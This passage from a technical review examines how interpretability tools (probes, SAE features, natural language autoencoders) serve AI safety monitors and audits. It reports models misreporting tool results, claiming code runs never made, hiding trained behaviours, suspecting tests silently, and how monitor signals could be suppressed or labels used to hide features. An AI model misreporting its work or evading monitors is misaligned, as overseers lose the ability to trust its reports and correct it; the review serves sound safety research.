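The features chosen only by direction are the worrying ones for a monitor, because ablating them moved the probe's score three times as much as ablating the shared features but changed half as many answers. If unusual phrasing or further training suppressed such features, the monitor's score could fall while most of the behaviour continued. The main experiment covers one model, one layer and one task, so it can't show how common this is.

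In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) found some evidence that more accurate probes are more likely to have a causal effect. They looked for a direction that separates cases where a model abandons a correct answer after the user objects from cases where it keeps the answer. They removed this direction from three models and measured how often each still switched to a wrong answer.

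| Model | ROC-AUC of the direction | Change in switched answers, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |

Removing the most accurate direction cut switching by about a quarter, while removing the others had no clear effect. But three ablations on models of different sizes and families are too few to show that a direction's accuracy predicts its effect. The interval for the smallest model includes −4.8, so the true effect there could be as large as the one in Qwen2.5-7B. In a fourth model, Qwen2.5-14B, the direction scored 0.720. Aamir and Bin Adil predict that removing it would have no effect, but they did not test this.

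In both studies, removing the whole direction of the best probe changed the model's behaviour. Tiwari's study used a rough method to divide that direction into features, and it was this method that failed, so the two results conflict less than they first seem to. An engineer still can't assume that an accurate probe will be useful for control, because *AxBench*'s linear probes did badly at steering.

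### Does a probe need SAE features?

An engineer who has labeled examples may not need an SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues used 113 datasets to compare classifiers built on SAE features with five kinds of ordinary probe trained directly on the model's activations. For each dataset, they chose the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average activations differed most between positive and negative examples, then trained a small classifier on them.

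To imitate a real choice, the researchers picked whichever method did best on validation data, first from the ordinary probes alone and then with SAE classifiers added. Adding them slightly lowered the average test score. SAE classifiers also gave no overall advantage when examples were scarce, when one class was rare or when some examples were assigned to the wrong class. Ordinary probes did better when the test texts differed from the training texts.

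The researchers also had GPT-4o label the most useful feature for each dataset. One feature separated Italian places from others almost perfectly, with a ROC-AUC of 0.989, but its label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". An engineer who searched the labels for "Italy" would have missed it.

Labels were more useful for discarding features. For three tasks where SAE classifiers performed poorly on new kinds of text, another language model ranked eight features by how relevant their labels were. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the ROC-AUC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another. On the third, the classifier apparently needed all eight.

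These gains recovered only a small part of the loss, because features with sensible labels also failed on the new texts. One feature, labelled "mentions of living rooms", scored 0.99 on English sentences and 0.64 on French ones. It didn't activate on the French phrase for "living room". A reader couldn't tell from the label that the feature depends on the language, and a monitor built on the feature would miss the French phrase too.

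Smith and colleagues reached a similar result on a task closer to safety. They tested monitors for harmful requests on 3,850 prompts from datasets not used in training, some with new jailbreaks (wordings designed to get around a model's safeguards). A linear probe scored 0.999. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training data. A group of about 20 features could, but it did noticeably worse than the probe on the new prompts. The researchers also chose these features using examples rather than labels, so labels did not cause the shortfall.

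Part of the reason is that an SAE only approximates the activations. A probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction scored about 0.05 lower on the new prompts than one trained on the original activations. Training the SAE further on chat data closed about half the gap between SAE features and the probe. After these results and similar ones from other groups, the team made basic SAE research a lower priority.

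Smith and colleagues point out that the comparison is slightly unfair to SAEs, because they used SAE features to find the question-mark problem and others like it, then cleaned the data before training the probe. Kantamneni and colleagues showed that an engineer can find similar problems without an SAE, by looking at the texts that an ordinary probe scores highest. But existing labels make the check quicker.

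### How two SAE monitors choose their features

Two monitors from 2026 do use SAE features with some success, and neither chooses them by label.

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, built a monitor that checks each token as a model writes it. They start with examples that are already sorted into safe and unsafe, and record each feature's highest activation in every example. Each feature then gets the score

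s = (unsafe mean − safe mean) / (unsafe standard deviation + safe standard deviation)

If a feature's activation has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1 on unsafe examples, and a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on safe ones, its score is (4 − 1)/(1 + 0.5) = 2. The monitor typically keeps the 32 features with the highest scores. At each token, it multiplies each feature's activation by s, adds up the results and stops the output if the total is too high.

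*NExT-Guard* averaged an F1 of 90.8 on three sets of user requests and 84.3 on three sets of model responses, while the best competing token-by-token monitors averaged 84.4 and 77.0. Its advantage on responses comes almost entirely from one dataset, SafeRLHF, where it scored 88.8 and its best competitor scored 63.7. It did worse than the competitor on one of the two remaining response datasets (81.2 against 84.6) and about the same on the other (82.9 against 82.7).

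Fang and colleagues chose features using examples from publicly available safety datasets. If SafeRLHF was one of those datasets, the monitor may have adapted to its standard for what counts as unsafe. Their main comparison also leaves out an ordinary probe trained on the same examples, so the SAE may not be why the monitor works.

Mallagundla and Patel (2026), in *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*, did test whether the SAE was necessary. Their monitor assigns each token to one of seven topics, such as legal, financial or healthcare, so that a company could notice when its billing assistant starts giving legal advice. The monitor is a small network trained on 150 of 16,384 SAE features at each of ten layers. The researchers tried several ways of choosing those features, including by total activation and by how much a feature's average activation differs between topics.

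Networks trained on the raw activations matched this performance only when they were several times larger. The SAE therefore made the monitor smaller, but not more accurate. Mallagundla and Patel also cite a system at the technology company Rakuten that used classifiers on SAE features to detect personal data. These classifiers generalized from synthetic training data to real traffic better than other probes did. SAE features can thus be worth using in some monitors, but these results are not evidence for choosing them by label.

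### One bad feature in a million exchanges

The effect of a mislabelled feature depends on how rare the harm is. Suppose a monitor reads one million exchanges, 100 of them harmful. It catches 90% of the harmful ones and raises a false alarm on 1% of the rest.

An engineer then adds a feature labelled "instructions for making weapons", which in fact responds to ordinary chemistry homework. The system sends an alert if either the original monitor or the new feature fires. The new feature activates on 0.5% of the harmless exchanges, none of which the monitor had already flagged, and catches no harmful exchanges that the monitor missed.

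| | Original monitor | With the mislabelled feature |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful exchanges caught | 90 | 90 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | 14,999 |
| Total alerts | 10,089 | 15,089 |
| Share of alerts that are about real harm | 0.89% | 0.60% |
| Review time at two minutes per alert | 336 hours | 503 hours |

Even the original monitor sends 112 alerts for each harmful exchange it catches. The new feature raises that to 168 and adds 167 hours of work, without catching any more harmful exchanges. A classifier trained on examples would largely avoid this, because it would learn to give the useless feature a weight near zero.

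A small test would probably miss the feature's false alarms. With 72 harmless texts, the chance of seeing none is about 70%, and it takes about 600 texts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Running the feature on 10,000 ordinary exchanges would produce about 50 false alarms, and the engineer could read a few to see what triggers them. This check takes little effort and requires no ablation.

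Missed cases are harder to notice. Suppose the engineer instead replaces a good feature with one whose label is too broad, and the monitor catches 60% of harmful exchanges rather than 90%. It now misses 40 harmful exchanges instead of 10, but total alerts fall only from 10,089 to 10,059, so reviewers would not notice the change from their workload. The engineer needs known examples of harm to measure the loss, and could have used those examples to choose the feature.

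## Can a reviewer trust the explanation attached to an alert?

An alert can be justified even when its explanation of what happened is false. Suppose a coding agent ends its report with "all 40 tests pass" but never ran the tests. A probe trained on dishonest reports gives the sentence a high score, and the system correctly sends an alert.

Suppose a model reports tests it did not run, and an alert flags the report with the message "the model is hiding a failed test". The reviewer searches the log for a failed test, finds none, and closes the case as a false alarm. If the message had been "the model is reporting tests it did not run", the same reviewer would have searched for a test run, found none, and rejected the model's report.

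This mistake is more likely when most alerts are false alarms, because closing the case is then usually right. The probe's ROC-AUC depends only on the score, so it would not reveal the problem. To test the message, researchers have to check whether it distinguishes what happened from similar events that did not.

A feature's label can't explain a specific alert well, because the explainer wrote it before the incident, using other texts. A newer method writes a separate description for each activation.

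### How a natural language autoencoder works

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced this method at Anthropic in May 2026. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) compresses an activation and rebuilds it, as an SAE does, but the compressed form is English text instead of a list of feature scores. It consists of two language models, both made from copies of the model under study. Training repeats four steps:

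1. Run the original model on a text and record its activation h at one token and one layer.
2. Insert h into the first copy, the verbalizer, at a point where a word would normally enter. The verbalizer writes four or five short passages describing it.
3. Give only those passages to the second copy, the reconstructor, which produces an estimate ĥ of the activation.
4. Measure the squared distance between h and ĥ. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce it, and reward the verbalizer for text that keeps it small.

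The researchers report the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average error of the NLA) / (average error of always guessing the mean activation)

If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.50 and the NLA gives an error of 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. The NLAs for three Claude models reached FVEs of 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require readable English. In early experiments, some runs drifted into garbled text while reconstruction kept improving. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which read the text before each activation and described what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. A penalty later kept the verbalizer close to this style. The fluent, explanatory tone of NLA text comes from one model's guesses about another, so it is not a sign that the content is accurate.

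### Why good reconstruction allows false statements

Training rewards a description for picking out the right activation, and a partly false description can do that. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) distinguish clauses that identify an activation from clauses that characterise what it does. They imagine an activation described as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as "the model deciding to soften bad news". The reconstructor may need only the first part of that description. If someone replaced the second part with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only to the extent that the new wording changed the reconstructed activation.

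*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested a public NLA for Qwen2.5-7B on 40 conversations. For each conversation, the paper compared the NLA's explanation with explanations of eight other conversations. In all 320 comparisons, the reconstructor came closer to the real activation when given the conversation's own explanation.

Denamganaï then had another model change a single claim in each explanation. In one case, the explanation described a question about trademark compliance, and the model changed "trademark" to "copyright". The original explanation beat the altered version in only 60.2% of comparisons (95% confidence interval: 47% to 73%), so the reconstructor may have been doing no better than guessing.

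| Change to the explanation | Average increase in reconstruction error |
|---|---|
| One claim made false, other words kept | 0.06° |
| Light rewording, same meaning | 1.78° |
| Explanation of a different conversation | 23.86° |

The reconstructor therefore penalised a true description in new words about 30 times as heavily as a false one in nearly the same words.

This experiment was small, tested only one NLA, and relied on the original explanation being true. NLAs often invent details, so some comparisons may have been between two false claims, which could move the result closer to 50%. A human reviewer could also settle the trademark question by reading the conversation. Claims about a model's plans or motives are harder to check that way, and Denamganaï did not test any.

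Denamganaï also cites an experiment in which Zhang and Turner started an NLA from deliberately implausible descriptions. After training, its FVE was 0.68, close to the 0.70 of an ordinary NLA, but a judge model rated only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the ordinary one. Even 7.6% is low, which suggests a strict judge or a poor NLA, but in either case training for reconstruction did little to remove implausible claims.

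Different training might help. Denamganaï proposes rewarding explanations that favour a true account over a similar false one. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) proposes preference optimisation, which trains a model on comparisons between better and worse outputs.

### How often is the text wrong?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran five tests in which they could predict what an activation should contain, such as a user's occupation when the conversation reveals it. Accuracy rose during training on all three Claude models, though sometimes only slightly. On a classification test, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86%. The researchers note that a language model given the original text would probably do well on all five tests. The results therefore show that training makes the explanations more informative, but not that an NLA finds anything a careful reader of the transcript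 would miss.

They also checked whether the explanations contained a private code shared by the two copies. Paraphrasing the explanations, reordering their points or translating them into French reduced the FVE only slightly, so most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The explanations made false claims about the input at what the researchers call "a substantial rate", which stayed roughly flat during training. Given a text about Korean historical records, for example, the NLA named a particular source that the text did not mention. The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract and check such claims, and found three patterns:

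- Claims about general themes were true more often than names, quotations and other details.
- Claims that recurred in the explanations of several nearby tokens were more likely to be true.
- Deleting true claims damaged reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to verify a single claim.

Šekrst and Geld point out that the third pattern may reflect closeness to the subject rather than truth, because deleting related false claims also did more damage than deleting unrelated ones.

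Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the explanations for their themes. That is sensible advice for an investigation, but it is less suited to an alert. In the coding example, both messages share the theme of a dishonest test report, but the reviewer's decision depends on the detail.

The measured errors also involve only claims about the input, which researchers can check against the input itself. They can't check a claim like "the model wants to mislead the user" this way. Šekrst and Geld suggest using the error rate on checkable claims as a minimum estimate of the error rate on the rest, but acknowledge that the two rates may differ.

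### What did the Claude Opus 4.6 audit confirm?

Anthropic used NLAs in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the main findings by other methods.

| Behaviour | What the NLA text suggested | Independent check | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| An early version answered an English prompt in Russian | The model treated the user as a native Russian speaker | Researchers found training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers | How much of the behaviour this data caused |
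| The model reported 491 when a rigged tool returned 492 | It had already worked out 491 and relied on that | Attribution graphs, which estimate features' effects from gradients, showed the same | Whether it meant to deceive |
| The model behaved as usual in a safety test | It suspected a test but did not mention this | Three kinds of change to the conditions moved the NLA measure as predicted | Whether the state is a belief about being tested |

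The language case is the most convincing, because the NLA text led to a prediction about something outside the model. If the explanation had been wrong, the researchers would probably have found nothing when they searched the training data.

The tool case is the closest to an alert. The explanations mentioned deception only at the token where the model misreported the result, not at earlier tokens. The researchers concluded that the model was registering the discrepancy rather than planning to deceive. A reviewer who saw only the explanation for that token would have read an accusation of deception that the researchers rejected after checking the neighbouring tokens.

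For the third case, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as "aware" if any of the 50 explanations indicated a test. More than 5% of transcripts counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those 10, the model never mentioned a test in writing. Two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts also counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Steering the model towards awareness raised the share counted as aware, and steering it away lowered it. Rewriting the prompts to be more realistic lowered the share or left it unchanged.

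Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use. But a state that represents artificial-sounding prompts, or the usual format of a benchmark, would also respond to that difference. The evidence could then fit both "the prompt resembles a test" and "the model believes it is in a test", and a reviewer might react very differently to these two explanations.

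The measure can also miss test awareness that the model states outright. In an evaluation that gives the model an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the model wrote that it suspected a test more often than the NLA measure detected that suspicion. This was partly because the measure sampled only 50 tokens from a long answer, but the suspicion was missing even from the explanations of tokens next to where the model wrote it. A reviewer therefore shouldn't take an explanation that shows no problem as evidence that nothing is wrong.

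NLAs also let researchers test a statement causally. They edit the explanation, reconstruct an activation from both the original and the edited version, and steer the model with the difference between the two activations. When Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", they changed the explanation to describe a mouse. The model switched to a rhyme with "mouse" or "house", though steering worked only about half the time.

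In a second test, a user asked for an odd number while the system prompt showed a reward for even ones. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation made the model give odd numbers more often. But the original behaviour was fragile and apparently did not reproduce through Anthropic's public service. Šekrst and Geld argue that these results connect the edited words to a state that affects the output, but don't establish whether that state is a belief or something else, such as a representation of the instructions.

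### An audit with a known answer

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested NLAs on a model whose hidden behavior they already knew. In earlier work, researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about a fictional study, which described 52 biases shared by reward models. They then taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so. An auditing agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to discover that the model was exploiting known flaws in reward models.

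Agents with an NLA could succeed without seeing any of the model's training data. The researchers had not reliably observed this with earlier tools. SAEs did not reliably help. They revealed individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not the idea connecting them. An NLA still raised the agents' success rate when they could search all the training data, but it gave no benefit when they could search only the part containing the fictional study, where they already did well without one.

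Two choices probably helped the NLA. The researchers placed it at a layer where earlier work had already found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs at a later layer mentioned particular biases but not reward models, and an engineer auditing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model. The change was reasonable because the old rules undervalued such evidence, but NLAs supply that kind of evidence.

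Other results are mixed. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) used NLAs on models trained to conceal a secret word. The NLAs described how each model's activations differed from the original model's, and these descriptions revealed the word in most cases. This is encouraging because a secret word is easy to check. But Denamganaï cites AuditBench, a benchmark of 56 models with hidden behaviours, where tools that only question the model did better than tools that read its activations. The activation-reading tools included activation oracles, which are related to NLAs and answer questions about an activation.

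### What it costs to explain an alert

An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation. Explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take five million tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to do this for longer transcripts. Training also takes a lot of computing. For Gemma-3-27B, the main training stage took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors, or 576 processor-hours. The same NLA can be reused, since Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that it also works on lightly fine-tuned versions of its model, with a noticeable loss of quality only for the largest model they tested.

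An NLA requires too much computation to be practical as a trigger, but it can still write the message attached to an alert. Suppose an engineer uses it to explain ten tokens around each of the 10,089 alerts in the earlier example. The NLA would generate about 50 million tokens of output. Explaining every token in all one million exchanges, at 1,000 tokens per exchange, would take 500 billion, or about 10,000 times as many.

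### Reading words instead of sentences

The Jacobian lens, another method from Anthropic, turns an activation into a list of words. A Jacobian is a table of gradients that records how a small change in each number of an activation affects each number computed later. Researchers average these tables over many tokens to get one linear map per layer, which they can apply to any activation at that layer. The lens is meant to show intermediate steps, such as "Texas" when a model works out the capital of the state containing Dallas.

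Some tokens contribute very noisy gradients, which can make the list misleading. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version called the J++ lens. It groups similar activations, gives each group its own map, and learns weights for combining the maps. These weights mostly discard the groups with poor results. The J++ lens also filters out spurious words. In their preliminary tests, it found intermediate steps more reliably than the original lens.

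A list of words contains no false statements, but a reviewer who sees "test", "failed" and "hide" has to guess how they are connected, and could easily arrive at the same wrong story as in the coding example. Filtering out words that look out of place is also risky, because one of them may be the clue the reviewer needs.

NLA text has not yet been shown to improve ordinary labels. In a small 2026 test on 40 random features of Gemma 3 27B, an explainer wrote labels either from activating texts or from NLA descriptions of the activations in those texts. Both kinds of label scored close to chance on detection and fuzzing, so the test can't show which source is better. NLA text may also produce vague labels, because it describes everything in an activation and a feature is only one part of it.

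### Leads for investigators or grounds for action?

Laboratories increasingly want to know what a model leaves out of its written reasoning. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's team had moved from trying to understand models fully to work that could help safety immediately or within 18 months. Its priorities include catching misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of incidents. One reason for the urgency is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar shift to practical problems a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

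Anthropic has mostly used NLA text as a source of leads. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, monitoring of the model's behaviour first flags a transcript. A Claude-based investigator then uses an NLA to look for places in it where the model's internal state differs from what it wrote. Claude groups the findings into patterns, and people review them.

The same process also supported the conclusion that none of the patterns indicated a significant misalignment concern. NLA text is weaker evidence for reassurance than for suspicion, because an investigator can check a false lead and discard it but has nothing to check when a problem is missing from the text.

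Some public statements present such findings as facts about the model. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that interpretability analyses indicated the model was "aware that these actions are transgressive" while taking reckless or destructive actions. *Natural language autoencoders*, Anthropic's public announcement of the method, states that NLAs "revealed" a model thinking about how to avoid detection after it cheated on a training task. Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator who reads such statements will treat an explanation as testimony, or the lack of one as proof of innocence.

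They recommend putting claims that identify a state in one field and claims about its role in another, and marking the role claims as hypotheses until they pass a causal test. A case in the September system card shows how this could work in an alert. During a coding session, an early version of Mythos 5.1 proposed two strategies for a game's computer opponent and wrote, "in my runs v2 wins decisively", although it had no tool for running code. The NLA text described the model as "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment".

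The transcript shows that the model reported runs it had no means of carrying out, so an alert could state this as fact. The alert could add, as an unverified hypothesis, that the model internally represented the result as invented. The reviewer could reject the result on the first statement alone, but would need more evidence before treating the case as deliberate deception.

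## How much causal testing does each control need?

More evidence is worth paying for only if it could change what someone does. A causal test is therefore worth running when

cost of the test < chance that it changes the decision × loss avoided if it does

Suppose an engineer is about to add a feature to a control because of its label. At the speeds that Zhang and colleagues measured on Gemma-2-9B, ablating the feature on 1,600 prompts would take 6 to 11 seconds, so the computing costs almost nothing. The engineer's time costs more, because someone has to choose the prompts and the output measure and then interpret the result. Say the total is $20 per feature. With invented numbers for everything else, the rule gives:

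| Control | Chance the test changes the decision | Loss avoided | Worth paying up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible alert | 1% | $200 | $2 |
| Automatic block | 5% | $10,000 | $500 |
| Permanent edit | 20% | $200,000 | $40,000 |

The alert doesn't justify a $20 test. A feature that detects the right texts is useful in an alert whether or not it affects the output, so the test result would rarely change the engineer's mind. A reviewer can also dismiss a bad alert in minutes. The test is justified if the alert message includes a causal claim, such as "the model is drawing on knowledge of explosives", because the test could show that the claim is false.

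An automatic block also depends mainly on detection, which developers can check with ordinary examples. But a mistaken block cuts off legitimate users until someone notices, and some people will try to get around blocks. A causal test can show whether they could avoid the signal that triggers the block and still get the harmful answer.

A permanent edit depends entirely on the feature's effect, the aspect that ordinary labels describe worst. A developer that keeps the old weights can still undo the edit on its own servers, but it can't recall weights it has published.

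The $40,000 limit covers all the tests of one feature, including those that use other reference values, try other kinds of prompt or remove likely backups. Each further test is less likely to change the decision, so the engineer should stop when the next one costs more than it is worth.

The rule also assumes that the test result is correct. Suppose a quarter of the changed decisions are mistakes, for example because a backup hid an effect and the engineer dropped a feature that mattered. If a mistaken change costs as much as a correct one saves, the net chance of a useful change falls from 20% to 15% − 5% = 10%, and the ceiling falls to $20,000.

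### What a shortlist leaves out

The rule is harder to apply to features that nobody has picked. Each one is unlikely to matter, but there are thousands of them.

Suppose an engineer wants to find every feature in a 16,384-feature dictionary whose ablation noticeably reduces dangerous answers. The engineer uses labels to shortlist 100 features and tests them all, which removes the ones that the labels wrongly suggested. To look for features that the labels missed, the engineer also tests 300 of the remaining 16,284, chosen at random, and finds none.

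Even with that result, the shortlist could have missed many features that matter. If 1% of the remaining features mattered, the chance of finding none in 300 tests would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So the engineer can say with 95% confidence only that the share is below about 1%, which still allows about 163 missed features. If 40 of the shortlisted features turned out to matter, the shortlist might have found only 40 of the 203 that do.

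A convenient approximation is that no hits in n random tests puts the 95% bound at 3/n:

| Random tests, none of which finds a feature that matters | Features that labels could still have missed |
|---|---|
| 300 | 163 |
| 1,000 | 49 |
| 4,885 | 10 |

Bounding the misses at 10 therefore takes nearly 4,900 tests. This approximation is slightly too high, because each tested feature leaves the pool of possible misses. An exact calculation gives a bound of about 160 misses after 300 tests, and about 3,900 tests to lower the bound to 10. Either way, the engineer would have to test about a quarter of the dictionary or more, which would take 7 to 15 hours of computing with 1,600 prompts per feature. That is acceptable before a permanent edit but excessive for an alert.

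*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), which studies a refined form of attribution patching, reports the same asymmetry. False positives were not a serious problem, because testing the top candidates exposed them. False negatives were harder to deal with, because ruling them out completely would mean testing every part of the model.

They bounded the size of a missed effect instead of the number of misses. They patched many random groups of parts. For each part, they compared the average effect of the groups that contained it with that of the groups that didn't. If effects roughly add up, the difference estimates that part's own effect. A statistical test then gives an effect size that no part outside the shortlist is likely to exceed.

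Every run in this method provides evidence about every part, so over a set of prompts it took much less computation than testing the top 1,024 candidates on each prompt. Its weakness is that it assumes the parts' effects add together, which is false when one part can compensate for another.

### Why gradients find more of the misses

Random sampling finds rare features slowly. A second shortlist would be faster, provided that it doesn't miss the same features as the first. One based on more labels written from activating texts would probably miss them too, since those texts contain no evidence about the features' effects. The shortlist could instead use gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each feature and cover the whole dictionary at once.

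*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves that activation data alone can't in general determine what an intervention will do. In its simplest example, two activations always have the same value, but only the second affects the output. Someone who studied the first would find it perfectly correlated with the output and predict that raising it by 1 would raise the output by 1, but raising it has no effect.

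They also tested how much this matters in four language models. When ablating a single feature had any effect, a gradient correctly predicted the direction of that effect in 91–97% of cases. A linear fit between the feature's activation and the output was correct in only 17–35%. The fit could score below the 50% expected from guessing because the researchers counted a prediction of no change as wrong. It often predicted no change because it used only the last token's activation, and many of the features were active only on earlier tokens.

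In one example, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak". An activation-based method ranked one feature first for this task, but ablating that feature hardly changed the probability of "Turkish". Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised the probability from 0.349 to 0.403. The gradient approximately predicted both results. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing their overall results, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

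A fairer test is whether choosing features by gradient produces better sets. On new prompts, sets of up to ten features chosen by gradient had larger effects than sets chosen by correlation for every model and task. The gradient method also did better on average than the more sophisticated activation method from the Turkish example in three of the four models. None of these methods used written labels, but labels usually come from the same kind of evidence.

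Zhang and colleagues found nearly all of the ten strongest neurons on a given prompt by testing, in layers of 14,336 neurons, those with the largest gradient estimates. But a feature with a large effect can have a gradient close to zero, so the engineer should keep some random tests to check both shortlists for misses.

Labels can still be useful in the first stage, especially after testing. In *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo grouped features by how they responded to a few prompts about a chosen concept, then checked the groups' labels with 45,596 interventions. The groups had the predicted effects in all four factual subjects. This is encouraging for the features the method labeled, but it doesn't show how many relevant features the method missed.

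### Correcting many cheap guesses with a few exact tests

Sometimes the engineer needs an average instead of a list. Before relying on a dictionary, for example, the engineer may want to know what share of its labels correctly describe the features' effects. A language model could judge all 16,384 labels, but it would make some errors. Exact tests would be more accurate but more expensive, so the engineer might have the budget to test only 500 features.

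Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two. Their method estimates the average from the cheap judgements, then uses the exact tests to measure and remove the judge's average error:

estimate = average judgement on untested features − (average judgement on tested features − average test result)

Suppose the judge approves 60% of the labels in both groups, but the tests confirm only 45% of those tested. The estimate is 60% − (60% − 45%) = 45%. An engineer who treated the judgements as tests would report 60%, with a margin of error of less than one point. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) warns that the same mistake leads researchers to plan too few real tests.

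The 500 tests alone would also have given 45%. What the judgements can add is precision, because the 95% margin is

1.96 × √(variance of (judgement − result) / 500 + variance of judgement / 15,884)

The second term is tiny, so nearly everything depends on how well the judge agrees with the tests. These margins are for invented judges, with 45% of the labels correct in each case:

| Judge disagrees with the tests on | Margin of error |
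|---|---|
| No judge, 500 tests only | ±4.4 points |
| 5% of features | ±2.1 points |
| 25% of features | ±4.2 points |
| 40% of features | ±5.5 points |

With a judge that is wrong on 5% of features, 500 tests give an estimate as precise as about 2,200 tests would without the judge. A judge that is wrong on 25% barely improves precision, and one that is wrong on 40% reduces it. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the judgements a weight that falls towards zero when they are uninformative. An engineer who judged effects from ordinary labels would probably be in the lower half of this table, because those labels describe effects so unreliably.

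Gradients may be a better way to get estimates that take little compute. Zhang and colleagues used exact tests to correct their gradient estimates. Averaging those tests without the gradients gave 6 to 15 times as much error as the corrected estimates had. However, they favoured cases with large estimates when choosing what to test, instead of sampling at random, which may be why the correction made the estimates worse on one task.

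Prediction-powered inference requires that random sample. It also requires a judge developed without using the 500 results, so the engineer can't use them both to improve the judge's prompt and to measure its errors. The method helps little with rare misses, because if ten features in the dictionary matter, 500 random tests will probably include none of them.

### Stopping a test early

An engineer may not need all the planned runs if the first hundred agree closely. However, an ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid only for a sample size fixed in advance. An engineer who checks the interval at ten evenly spaced points during the runs has about a 19% chance of seeing it exclude the true value at least once.

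*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, July 2026) offers a way to keep checking without this problem. The engineer first states which prompts and interventions the claim covers and chooses a score that ranges from 0 to 1. After each run, the method updates an interval that has at least a 95% chance of containing the true average score throughout testing, however long it continues.

The more efficient version works like a series of bets. For each possible average m, an imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets that the true average is something else. After each score B, the gambler's money is multiplied by

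1 + λ(B − m)

where λ is the size and direction of the bet, chosen before seeing the score. If m is the true average, the game is fair, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. So when the gambler does reach $20, the engineer can rule out m.

Asiaee tested this on the Mary and John task in GPT-2 by running the model on an altered sentence and restoring the original activations of some attention heads. The score is the share of the lost preference for the right name that this recovers. If the preference falls from 3 on the original sentence to −1 on the altered one, and restoring the heads raises it to 2.8, the score is 3.8/4 = 0.95.

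| Heads restored | Average score | Runs to establish at least 0.90 | Runs to establish at least 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | 118 | 1,545 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 102 | 357 |

For the 13 heads, a simpler method that ignores how consistent the scores are needed 1,875 runs to establish 0.90, and couldn't establish 0.95 within 2,000. Across Asiaee's experiments, betting cut the number of runs by a factor of 10 to 30. Betting needs the fewest runs when scores vary little and the true average is far from the threshold, so a feature whose effect changes a lot between prompts will need more runs.

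Testing many features also requires more runs per feature, because some features will look good by chance. The simplest correction divides the 5% error rate among them. With 100 features, the gambler has to reach $2,000 instead of $20. Because the money multiplies from run to run, this takes only about 2.5 times as many runs per feature.

The method also lets engineers aim tests at suspected failures, if they reweight the results to match the original claim. But in one borderline case, reaching a certificate took a median of 1,217 runs with random testing and 3,800 with testing that adapted to past failures.

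A certificate covers only the interventions specified in it. Asiaee also tested a digit-recognition network after removing half the units in one layer. When a tenth of the remaining units took their values from another image, the reduced network agreed with the original about 99% of the time, and 64 runs were enough to establish agreement of at least 90%. When half of the remaining units took their values from another image, agreement fell to 69%. As Asiaee acknowledges, the method can make an estimate reliable but can't show that the engineer chose the right thing to estimate.

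### What the bounds take for granted

All these bounds assume that the tested prompts resemble later use. If they don't, more random features, a better judge or a longer run of bets would not reveal the mistake.

They also assume that the model writing the labels is not misleading the engineer on purpose. Testing the whole shortlist would expose harmless features with alarming labels, but it would miss any dangerous feature whose dull label kept it off the list. If an explainer hid ten important features this way, 300 random tests would have only about a 17% chance of including any of them. A gradient shortlist would be a better defence, because it doesn't use the labels. The engineer should also draw the random sample after the labels are final, so that the explainer can't label only the tested features honestly.

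### Is it enough to test the finished control?

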